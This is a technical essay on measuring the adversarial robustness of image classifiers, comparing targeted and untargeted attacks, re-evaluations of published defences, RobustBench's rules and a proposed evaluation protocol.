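Standard robust accuracy counts a husky misclassified as a malamute the same as a husky misclassified as a truck. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, suggests that an untargeted attack may have little impact when a dataset has many nearly identical classes, since confusing two dog breeds matters much less than confusing a person with a bird. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing similar classes is an adversarial success or just a plausible misclassification, and contrast it with a misread road sign that causes an accident. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, point out that some ImageNet labels are near synonyms, such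 as "screen" and "television".

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) conclude in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* that evaluators should measure the severity of errors as well as accuracy. In their example, a surveillance system that recognizes actions can mistake "playing" for "running" with little harm, but mistaking "robbing" for "running" defeats its purpose.

There are still good reasons to count every error, including a switch from one dog breed to another. The classifier named the right breed before the attack, and a change too small for a person to notice made it name the wrong one. The test is supposed to measure stability, and that is a failure of stability whatever the new answer is. If nobody needs to know the breed, the dataset should have one class for dogs, and robust accuracy on that coarser task would be the right figure.

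Weighting errors also requires a scale, and a scale made for one purpose can mislead when used for another. ImageNet has seven classes of fungi, including gyromitra, which is poisonous, and hen-of-the-woods, which people eat. WordNet groups them together, so a severity score based on it would rate confusing them as mild. Jeanneret and colleagues' example has the same problem, since "robbing" and "running" may well look alike. How much an error matters depends on how someone uses the answer, which the label hierarchy doesn't record.

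The two measurements capture different things, and an evaluator can report both. But measuring severity requires a separate attack, because grading the wrong answers that an ordinary untargeted attack happens to produce can badly understate the danger.

### Attacks that must leave the category

Shamsabadi and colleagues demonstrate this on ImageNet. They sorted the 1,000 classes into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles, and attacked 3,000 images, three per class. For each attack they recorded how often the model's answer changed and how often it moved to a different group. BIM, the basic iterative method, is the untargeted attack from Kurakin and colleagues' paper. It differs from PGD mainly in that it has no random start. The figures are for ResNet-50, an undefended network.

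| Attack | Any change of class | Change of group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| BIM, untargeted | 100% | 40.5% |
| BIM, least likely class | 100% | 96.9% |
| FilterFool, with a loss based on groups | 100% | 100% |

If every wrong class were equally likely, about 90% of the errors would fall outside the original class's group, so untargeted attacks stay within the group far more often than chance would predict. The least-likely-class version of BIM moved almost all of the images to another group, but an evaluator who saw only the untargeted BIM results might conclude that nearly 60% of them were safe from such a grave error. The untargeted attack missed these grave errors because it found milder ones more easily and stopped there.

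FilterFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues' own attack, goes directly for the group. For a true class in group $G$, it lowers

$$\sum_{i \in G} \max(z_i, 0) \; - \; \max_{t \notin G} z_t.$$

The first term lowers every positive logit in the group, so that the attack does not just replace one dog class with another. The second raises the logit of the strongest class outside the group. The 100% in the table is not comparable with a standard robustness test, because FilterFool imitates photographic filters, such as brightening or sharpening, and does not limit each pixel to a small change.

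More severe errors are harder for an attacker to cause on a robust model. Jeanneret and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on iNaturalist-H, a set of 1,010 species arranged in a tree of eight levels. They measured the severity of a mistake by how many levels up the tree the true and predicted species first share an ancestor. A network trained with a budget of 4/255 classified 31.40% of unaltered images correctly, and its mistakes averaged 3.21 levels. Under 50 steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 12.33%, but the average mistake was 3.20 levels. The attack produced many more errors, and they were about as severe as those the network already made. Networks trained with budgets of 6/255 and 8/255 showed the same pattern.

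They then changed the loss in three ways to control which species the attack aims for.

- The **Lower Hierarchical Attack** uses cross-entropy with only those wrong classes that are within a chosen distance of the true one.
- The **Greater Hierarchical Attack** keeps only the wrong classes at or beyond a chosen distance.
- The **Node-based Hierarchical Attack** gives each branch of the tree the highest logit among its species and attacks the choice between branches.

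The node-based attack caused the most severe errors and succeeded least often. The attack on distant species fell in between, likely because it raises the scores of distant species relative to the true one but leaves related species out of the loss, so a related species can still score highest. The attack on nearby species succeeded most often, and with a limit of five or six levels it lowered accuracy more than PGD did. Leaving out only the most distant species therefore made an untargeted attack stronger, which fits the gains Tian and colleagues got from concentrating the gradient.

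An attack restricted to severe errors overestimates ordinary robust accuracy, because it misses mild errors that count under the standard definition. A standard attack misses severe errors, so grading the errors it finds underestimates how severe the model's errors can be.

### More errors are not graver errors

Searching class by class does not by itself show which wrong classes an attack can reach. MultiTargeted stops at the first wrong prediction, and attacks that rank their targets by confidence start with the highest-ranked wrong class, which for a husky is likely to be another sled dog. If that search succeeds, the image counts as a failure, and the result does not show whether the image could also have been misclassified as a truck. Counting the images that such an attack breaks and an untargeted one misses makes robust accuracy more exact, but robust accuracy does not measure how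 serious the additional errors are.

The list of targets can also be too short to include a serious error. AutoAttack tries nine target classes per ImageNet image, and ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so all nine targets for an image of a canine could be other canines.

To find out whether an attack can push an image out of its group, an evaluator has to change the procedure in two places. The search must continue after a mild error, and it needs a different loss. The usual logit difference $z_t - z_y$ becomes positive as soon as truck overtakes husky, even if malamute is ahead of both. The quantity that matters is

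$$z_t - \max_{s \in G} z_s,$$

which is positive only if the target beats every class in the group. The guarantee for linear models carries over. When the logits are linear within the permitted set, this quantity is the smallest of several linear functions, and such a function has no false peaks on a convex set. One search per outside class then finds a grave error if there is one, provided that its steps are small enough near the points where two classes in the group have equal logits.

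Targeting every class outside an image's group takes many gradient computations on ImageNet. A canine has 870 such classes, so at 100 steps each, the attack needs 87,000 gradient computations per image if no search succeeds early. With Shamsabadi and colleagues' 11 groups, the evaluator could instead run one search for each of the ten other groups, raising whichever class in that group has the highest logit. This would take 1,000 computations. But each search would still target the leading class in its group, so it could miss another class that is reachable, as an untargeted attack with the margin loss can.

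## Published defences measured again

When researchers attack a published defence again, they often measure a much lower robust accuracy than its developers reported. The new attack usually differs from the old one in several ways. It may use another loss, different step sizes, more restarts or a separate search for each wrong class, so researchers can't tell from the drop in accuracy alone how much of it came from targeting each wrong class. To find out, they have to run an untargeted attack that includes the other changes.

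Croce and Hein's tests make this possible for most of the defences they attacked, because they ran Auto-PGD both with and without targets.

### Five CIFAR-10 defences

The table compares five published figures with three Auto-PGD results. The cross-entropy attack ran once per image, the untargeted DLR attack five times, and the targeted DLR attack once for each of the nine wrong classes. The budget was 8/255 for every defence except the one by Atzmon and colleagues, where it was 0.031, which is almost the same.

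| Defence | Published | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Targeted, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Mustafa and colleagues (2019) | 32.32% | 8.16% | 4.54% | 1.13% |
| Atzmon and colleagues (2019) | 43.17% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Zhang and Xu (2020) | 68.7% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 47.18% | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% |

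Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so a difference of about a point between a published figure and a new one may come from the choice of images.

The model from Pang and colleagues looks robust under cross-entropy attacks, classifying 93.52% of unaltered images and 89.48% of attacked images correctly. Untargeted DLR reduces accuracy on attacked images to 0.49%, and the untargeted margin loss reduces it to less than 0.2%. The published robustness figure was 31.4 points too high, and targeting specific classes accounts for less than half a point of that correction.

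Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), looked into the same defence and found very unusual logits. The network computes a list of features $g(x)$, each class $i$ has a fixed centre $\mu_i$, and the model predicts the class with the nearest centre. Its logits are

$$z_i = -\|g(x) - \mu_i\|^2.$$

The defended model's highest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, a gap so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each wrong class $t$ in turn, minimizing the squared distance to its centre, $\|g(x') - \mu_t\|^2$, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

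That last result is due to replacing cross-entropy rather than to searching over all classes, since Croce and Hein's untargeted attacks got about as low. The same is true of a version of the defence that adds adversarial training. Its published figure was 55.0%. Untargeted DLR lowered it to 44.56%, and adding targets lowered it only to 43.50%.

For the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, even the choice of loss made little difference. A single untargeted run of Auto-PGD with ordinary cross-entropy measured 8.16% accuracy, about 24 points below the published figure. Step size mattered much more. With five runs of standard PGD and the same loss, accuracy was 17.04% when each step was a tenth of the perturbation budget and 4.39% when it was twice the budget. Using targets lowered accuracy by about three more points.

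On the model from Atzmon and colleagues, which has very large logits, the untargeted margin loss reduced accuracy to about 40.0%, lower than targeted DLR did. Targeted DLR gave accuracy 3.34 points lower than untargeted DLR, but this apparent gain from targets came from comparing them with an untargeted loss that worked badly on this model. Standard PGD with small steps reduced accuracy to 40.37% using the margin loss but only to 57.45% using untargeted DLR.

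**Zhang and Xu.** The published figure was 31.2 points higher than the targeted result. Untargeted DLR accounts for 19.3 of those points and the targets for the other 11.9. Cross-entropy would not have revealed any problem, since it gave a higher accuracy than the developers had reported. The split also depends on the step size. Standard PGD with DLR and steps of twice the budget lowered accuracy to 46.72% without targets, which leaves 9.2 points for the targets. A targeted attack might also have done better with such large steps, but Croce and Hein did not test that combination.

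**Ding and colleagues.** The whole correction came from targeting the attacks. With five runs each, untargeted Auto-PGD gave robust accuracies between 49.36% and 50.26% with the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, all above the published 47.18%. An evaluator who repeated the test with these attacks would have found nothing wrong with the published figure. Targeted Auto-PGD gave 41.74%. FAB works quite differently, but it also needed targets to get below the published figure. Its untargeted form gave exactly 47.18%, and its targeted form gave 42.47%.

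### Large corrections without any targets

Some of Croce and Hein's largest corrections came from six randomized classifiers, which they attacked only with untargeted versions of Auto-PGD. For three of the six, they computed the gradient 20 times at each step and used the average to reduce the noise. Randomness had little influence on the other three, so they attacked those without averaging.

Across nine combinations of model and budget, AutoAttack measured robust accuracy 5.9 to 37.7 points below the published figures. Untargeted Auto-PGD always measured lower robust accuracy with cross-entropy than with DLR. On one model with a published figure of 47.6%, it measured 11.69% with cross-entropy and 15.88% with DLR. Nobody tried targets here, so they might have helped too, but the results show that a published figure can be far too high for reasons unrelated to target classes.

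Targets are also of little use when the gradient is misleading for every class. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch on a different set of activations, which makes the logits jump. Croce and Hein's targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD both left its accuracy above 31%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 small random changes to the image at each step. After 100 steps, their untargeted attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, compared with a published 50.0%. The two teams attacked different networks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference between their results.

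### Feature denoising and random targets

The choice of attack can also change which of two models looks more robust. In 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues published ImageNet models with "denoising" blocks, extra layers meant to remove the noise that an attack adds to a network's internal features. Under attacks that each aimed at a randomly chosen class, their 152-layer network was more robust with these blocks than without them.

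The denoising network also did better than the plain one under Gowal and colleagues' untargeted PGD, but not under MultiTargeted. Without any attack, it classified 66.8% of the first 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 64.1% for the plain network.

Gowal and colleagues point out that the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict, because random targets measure something else. Let $R(x)$ be the number of wrong classes that some permitted change to image $x$ can make the model predict. For $n$ test images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, a perfect search towards one random target per image gives an expected accuracy of

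$$\text{random-target accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R(x_i)}{C-1},$$

if the evaluator counts an image as a failure only when the attack reaches its target. Robust accuracy on the same images is the share with $R(x_i) = 0$. The random-target figure depends on how many classes an attacker can reach, whereas robust accuracy depends only on whether there is at least one.

Suppose three ImageNet models classify every unaltered image correctly:

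| Model | Images with a reachable wrong class | Reachable classes on each of those images | Random-target accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 94.0% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 20 | 98.8% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 200 | 96.0% | 80% |

Models A and B are equally robust, but B looks much better under random targets because it has fewer reachable classes. Model B even looks better than C, which is twice as robust. A random-target test can therefore rank models in the wrong order and overstate their accuracy. Counting any wrong prediction as a failure would find more errors, but the result would still depend on which targets the evaluator drew.

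A difference like the one between A and B may explain the denoising result. Gowal and colleagues infer from the random-target tests that the denoising network has fewer reachable classes. That would also make it look stronger under untargeted PGD, which missed more errors in their simulation with linear models when fewer classes were reachable. They don't report the number of reachable classes for either network, so this is still a hypothesis. Both networks were trained against random-target attacks, and such training could make many classes unreachable for an image while leaving the easiest one reachable.

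Random-target figures are still useful for estimating how often an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer would succeed, when the evaluator doesn't know which answer that is. They don't measure robustness against an attacker who is satisfied with any error.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, to break thirteen defences from three leading conferences. For three of these defences, including the one by Pang and colleagues, they ran a separate search for each wrong class.

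For another of the three, they reported accuracy partway through, which puts an upper limit on how much the targets contributed. This defence, based on error-correcting codes, combines many small classifiers that each answer a yes-or-no question about the image. Each class has its own pattern of answers, and the defence predicts the class whose pattern is closest to the answers it gets. The published accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and still nearly 40% at 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The accuracy of nearly 40% was a clear sign that the original attack had failed.

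The code applied a sigmoid function, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in succession, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues took out the unnecessary operations and switched to a margin-type loss, and accuracy fell below 20%. They then made three more changes:

- They targeted each of the nine wrong classes.
- They started each search from five random points.
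- They counted an error at any step, even if the final image was classified correctly.

Together these changes reduced accuracy to less than 5%. At least 37 percentage points of the correction therefore came before the attack used any targets. The three later changes together account for less than 20 points, and it is unknown how much of that came from adding targets.

The third case, asymmetrical adversarial training, is different because choosing a target class makes the attacker's goal easier to write down. The defence has an ordinary classifier and ten detectors, one per class. If the classifier predicts dog, the dog detector scores the image and rejects it if the score is too low. A successful attack must make the classifier predict a wrong class and make that class's detector accept the image.

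The developers had tested this defence with an untargeted attack. It first raised the margin loss until the classifier made an error, then raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors. But the two steps can lead to different classes. If the classifier predicts dog while the attack raises the truck detector's score, the dog detector still rejects the image.

Tramèr and colleagues fixed the class $t$ in advance and used the loss

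$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i & \text{while this difference is below a small constant } \kappa, \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards,} \end{cases}$$

where $h_t$ is the score of the detector for class $t$. The attack first gets the classifier to predict $t$ by a small margin and then works only on the matching detector. With 100 steps for each of the nine targets, it reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a setting where the detectors wrongly reject 5% of unaltered images.

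A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers' attack raised the highest wrong-class score regardless of the true class's score. If an image of a cat scores 5 for cat and 4 for dog, adding 10 to both scores increases the attack's loss from 4 to 14, but the prediction is still cat. An attack using a targeted loss that compares the detectors' scores lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

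In both versions, the new loss and the targets were introduced together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the falls of 19 and 18 points. An untargeted attack could also follow the detector of whichever class the classifier currently predicts. Tramèr and colleagues rejected this option because the attack wastes its progress against one detector whenever the prediction switches to another wrong class, but they report no results for it. By their reasoning, targets matter more here than in ordinary classification, where the margin loss already matches the attacker's goal exactly.

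They broke the other ten defences without searching every class. Against a defence that compresses images with a Fourier-type transform, they used an untargeted attack because it ran ten times faster, although they expected it to need larger changes. It still needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended model. Against an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions, tripling the step size of ordinary PGD reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack succeeded on the remaining images.

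### How researchers chose the cases

The finding that target classes mattered in three of thirteen cases cannot be generalised to all defences, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their sample for variety. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and if they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported every defence they had chosen, so the results did not influence the selection. Croce and Hein tested many more models, but only those they could obtain or retrain, and several developers did not reply or could not provide a model.

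The most dramatic failures also give a misleading idea of how much the targets matter. For eight CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's comparison, the published figure was more than 20 points above the targeted Auto-PGD result. For 13 other CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the difference was between 2 and 5 points. Choosing the best of the three untargeted Auto-PGD losses for each model separates the part of the correction that needs no targets:

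| Group | Models | Average correction | Without targets | Added by targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure more than 20 points too high | 8 | 27.6 points | 21.1 points | 6.5 points |
| Published figure 2 to 5 points too high | 13 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

Targets account for about a quarter of the correction in the first group and almost half in the second. Studying only the badly broken defences would therefore overstate the points that targets usually add and understate their share of an ordinary correction. These shares are approximate because the targeted attack used more steps than each untargeted one and the developers' original attacks varied.

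Reports of broken defences also leave out models whose published figures were right, even though the choice of attack can matter for these models too. Qin and colleagues had reported 52.81% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model after an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%. This was the only one of the 49 deterministic models in Croce and Hein's main evaluation for which AutoAttack did not lower the published figure. The model's accuracy was 54.99% under untargeted Auto-PGD with the most effective loss and 52.85% under targeted Auto-PGD, a difference of 2.1 points.

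## How robustness benchmarks are run, and how they should be

An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard listed Qin and colleagues' model at the robust accuracy its developers reported, because AutoAttack's figure was slightly higher. This is the right choice for a single model, since the lowest figure within a threat model is always closest to the true value. But a leaderboard also ranks models, and a ranking is fair only if every model is tested with the same attacks.

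### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models instead of relying on the developers' figures. Croce and colleagues ask for a public paper and the trained weights, although developers don't have to publish the weights. Developers who don't share the weights with the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves, but the maintainers mark the result as unverified and may remove it later.

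They also exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradients are zero for most inputs. A network that rounds its pixel values, for example, doesn't respond to tiny changes, so PGD has nothing to follow.
- Classifiers with random components, which can give different answers to the same image.
- Classifiers that solve an optimization problem each time they make a prediction. Computing gradients through that process is difficult or very expensive.

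Such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that excluding these defences may bias the leaderboard, but they consider reliable figures more important than covering every defence. They plan to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests become available.

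The alternative is to let evaluators design their own tests using general advice, such as the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, which warn against relying on one untargeted attack. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow these guidelines could overestimate robustness. They blame the need to tune attacks for every new defence, so they designed AutoAttack with no settings to tune. They recommend it as a minimal test for any new defence. An earlier project, RobustML, depended entirely on evaluations submitted by other researchers, and Croce and colleagues report that it received too few to give a full picture of the field.

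The RobustBench leaderboard grew from 63 CIFAR-10 entries for the $\ell_\infty$ threat model in 2021 to 98 in Bunzel's 2026 review, and the highest robust accuracy rose from 66.56% to 75.28%. Bunzel calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, and AutoAttack is still its standard test. RobustBench also ranks models under $\ell_2$ changes and under common image corruptions, which involve no attacker and therefore no target classes.

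### Results from stronger attacks

Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, developers can adapt a defence until the attack fails, even though adversarial examples still exist. RobustBench's maintainers therefore accept results from other attacks, and by 2021 the leaderboard had a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone had measured. In May 2026 the project's software page still invited researchers to submit better attacks and attacks designed for particular defences.

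This column barely changed for the top three CIFAR-10 models that year. Their developers had combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which lowered robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%, from 65.88% to 65.87% and from 64.64% to 64.58%. These differences amount to two, one and six images out of 10,000, too few to change the models' order.

The early leaderboard had only one column for robust accuracy, so it mixed results from different attacks. One model had 57.20% under AutoAttack but was listed at the lower 57.14% its developers had reported. It therefore tied with HYDRA, a pruned network that also had 57.14% but no result from a stronger attack. The first model lost its lead because its developers had tested it more thoroughly. With two columns, readers can use the AutoAttack figures to compare models and the lowest figures to judge how robust each one is.

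Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack without tunable settings consistently beats it on many models with a similar amount of computation. PMA combined with targeted Auto-PGD comes close to meeting this condition, since it was both faster and stronger than AutoAttack in tests by Xie and colleagues. Speed matters because, as they point out, AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train. But all 29 models they tested came from a leaderboard that excludes many defences with masked gradients, and both attacks in the pair need gradients.

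AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason, and it issues a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000) after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All defence, whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

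The warning doesn't show the size of the remaining error. The MNIST model with close proven bounds would probably trigger it, but AutoAttack's final figure for that model was less than 1 point too high. The warning also doesn't show whether AutoAttack targeted the right classes. If an ImageNet photograph has an adversarial example only in a class that AutoAttack never targets, both the gradient-based attacks and Square Attack may miss it, in which case no warning appears.

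### What "untargeted" means on a leaderboard

The headings on RobustBench's early leaderboard read "Untargeted, AutoAttack", although two of AutoAttack's four attacks use target classes. "Untargeted" refers to the attacker's goal, which is to cause any wrong answer, and the target classes are only a way of searching for one.

| Test | What counts as a success | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | Any wrong class | Without targets |
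| MultiTargeted | Any wrong class | One target class at a time |
| AutoAttack | Any wrong class | With and without targets |
| Random-target evaluation | Usually only the class drawn | One target class per image |

Untargeted PGD, MultiTargeted and AutoAttack all estimate the same robust accuracy, so an evaluator can compare their results directly and trust the lowest. Results from random-target evaluations aren't comparable with these, as the dispute over feature denoising showed.

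### Three recent papers

Researchers still choose very different tests. Three papers can't establish how common each choice is, but they illustrate when the choice matters.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take their robust accuracies from RobustBench as a baseline for worst-case performance, and note that these figures assume an untargeted attacker. They estimate the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, this dimension falls as robust accuracy rises. The networks range from 0% to more than 71% robust accuracy, so an error of a few tenths of a point in AutoAttack's figures would hardly affect the trend. They also left out models with masked gradients, for which AutoAttack's errors could have been much larger.

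*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) uses four untargeted attacks: PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. Its main CIFAR-10 result, 67.96% accuracy under FGSM, can't be compared with a RobustBench figure because a single step finds far fewer errors than PGD.

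Dang and colleagues also report 83.0% accuracy under DeepFool, higher than their main figure of 77.08% on unaltered images. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images if both come from the same model and test set, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. The two figures presumably come from different models or images, or were counted differently. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks would avoid the problem and give one figure no higher than the lowest of the four.

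In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) ask how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to break most of a group of models. For groups of 20 MNIST classifiers, they run untargeted PGD on the average cross-entropy loss of the models they have not yet broken. Each attack makes three runs of 40 steps and keeps the final image from the run with the highest average loss.

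The image with the highest average loss isn't always the one that breaks the most models. Suppose one run against three models ends with losses of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5, while another ends with 0.75 for each. At a loss of 0.5, a model still gives its original answer a probability of 61%, so the first image breaks only one model. At 0.75 the probability is 47%, so the second image could break all three models if a single other class had the remaining 53% in each. The attack keeps the first image because its average loss is 1.33, compared with 0.75 for the second.

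Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives an upper bound on the number of inputs an attacker needs. Their main MNIST finding, that breaking a more diverse group of models takes more inputs, could be partly due to the attack if it works less well on diverse groups. Searching class by class would be difficult because the models can make different errors on the same image, and nine wrong classes for each of 20 models give $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, combinations of targets. Using the margin loss and keeping the image that breaks the most models would improve the attack with much less computation.

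### A protocol for ordinary classifiers

For a classifier with usable gradients and no random components, the evidence supports the following procedure.

1. **Fix the threat model and count any wrong class as an error.** Keep results for random targets in a separate table.
2. **Run one untargeted attack on every image.** Use a margin-type loss, for example PMA or Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. A single run breaks most of the vulnerable images, and it can switch classes where a search with a fixed target would get stuck.
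3. **Run targeted attacks on the images that survive.** With ten classes, target all nine wrong ones. With hundreds, start with the classes that have the highest logits or the nearest estimated boundaries.
4. **Add more targets until robust accuracy stops falling.** Keep the number of steps per target the same, because splitting a fixed budget among more targets weakens every search.
5. **Run Square Attack on the remaining images.** If it breaks more than a few, the gradients may be misleading.
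6. **Pool the results.** An image counts as broken if any attack caused an error at any step.

Pooling attacks matters even when they seem equally strong. Suppose two attacks each break 400 of 1,000 images, and 300 of these are the same images. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, and so does their average. But together they break 500 images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 50%. Croce and colleagues relay Carlini's criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, made the mistake of averaging over attacks.

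The next example shows how the procedure might go for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 100 steps per run. The numbers are invented. The broken images in the first row include those that the model gets wrong without any attack.

| Stage | Images attacked | Images broken | Gradient computations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 1,000 | 400 | 100,000 |
| Targets 1 to 9 | 600 | 30 | 540,000 |
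| Targets 10 to 18 | 570 | 4 | 513,000 |
| Targets 19 to 36 | 566 | 1 | 1,018,800 |
| Targets 37 to 72 | 565 | 0 | 2,034,000 |

The last stage takes almost half of the 4.2 million gradient computations and finds no errors, so it is reasonable to stop there. The measured robust accuracy is 56.5%. However, 927 wrong classes remain untested, and some of them may contain errors that the ranking missed. Attacking all of these classes on a random sample of the surviving images would bound the number of such errors.

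Targets 10 to 18 broke four more images, but those nine runs also added nine random starts, so either the new classes or the new starts could be responsible. To check, the evaluator can repeat the first nine targets with new starting points and the same number of steps. If this also breaks about four more images, there is no evidence that this model needs the extra targets, and further restarts may be just as useful.

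A robustness evaluation should report the number of targets, how the evaluator ranked them, the loss, the steps and restarts per target, and the total number of gradient computations. Without these details, "targeted PGD on ImageNet" could mean nine searches per image or 999. Publishing which images each attack succeeded on also helps, because later evaluators can combine those results with their own. If the severity of errors matters, the evaluator must also record the classes the model predicted and continue searching after the first mild error.

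Anyone who proposes a new attack should test it on many models. In 2021, the two best attacks on the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may already be overfitted to this model and the TRADES model.

### Models that are far from linear

Extra restarts may help more than extra targets if the logits are highly nonlinear within the permitted set, as Gowal and colleagues' results on two large MNIST networks suggest. An evaluator who doesn't know how linear a model is can split the budget between the two. On a model with ten classes, 18 runs per image allow one targeted run for each wrong class and nine untargeted runs with the margin loss. If the untargeted runs succeed on images where the targeted runs fail, adding restarts of both kinds makes sense.

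### Randomised defences

The pooling rule doesn't work for a classifier with random components. Suppose such a classifier has a 1% chance of error each time it sees an image. An attack that checks the prediction at each of 900 steps will see at least one error with probability $1 - 0.99^{900}$, or about 99.99%, even if its changes to the image never make an error more likely. Counting that as a failure would put the defence's measured robust accuracy near zero.

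Robust accuracy therefore needs a different definition. If $q(x')$ is the probability of an error on the altered image $x'$, a natural choice is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} q(x')\right).$$

To test a randomised defence, the evaluator runs the attack to produce a final image, then runs the classifier on that image many times with new random draws and records how often it misclassifies the image. For some randomised defences, Croce and Hein's attack averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each step. With that averaging, a run of 100 steps takes 2,000 gradient computations, and nine targets would take 18,000. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy loss is therefore a sensible first choice, and it also did better than DLR in their tests.

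A defence can also randomise the input. Dang and colleagues add small Gaussian noise to the test images to disrupt the attacker's changes. An attacker who knows about the noise can average over it too. But Croce and colleagues note that averaging may not be enough against every randomised defence, which is one reason they exclude such defences from the leaderboard.

### Defences that need their own attack

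For some defences, the standard procedure gives only a first estimate of robustness. These include defences that reject suspicious images, solve an optimization problem before answering, or use operations that block the gradient. The evaluator has to work out what an attacker must achieve and write a loss for that goal. Using target classes can help, as in Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a defence with a separate detector for each class, but it won't fix an unsuitable loss. RobustBench's maintainers value attacks tailored to a defence but note that they are time-consuming and impossible to standardize.

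### Classifiers that compare images with text

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without a fixed set of classes. CLIP converts an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and a description $c$, such as "a photo of a cat", into another list $g(c)$. It then chooses the description with the highest cosine similarity,

$$s_c(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\| \, \|g(c)\|}.$$

A class-by-class attack can use $s_t - s_y$ in place of the logit difference. The attacker changes only the image, so the text embeddings need to be computed only once, and attacking each target takes about as much compute as it does for an ordinary classifier.

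However, the evaluator chooses the descriptions, and adding a wrong description to the list can create new errors but never removes one. An attack on an image of a husky may fail when the only alternatives are "truck" and "ship", but succeed once the list includes "malamute". Two robust accuracies for the same CLIP model are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same descriptions, and the report should include the full list along with the targets.

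Salvatore and colleagues ran targeted searches on CLIP. They started from random noise and changed the image until its similarity to a chosen description reached 0.6, about twice the usual value for a natural image that fits a simple description. The resulting images still looked like noise to people. These searches show how easily an attacker can reach a chosen description from noise, but they don't measure robust accuracy because they had no perturbation limit and didn't start from an image the model classified correctly.
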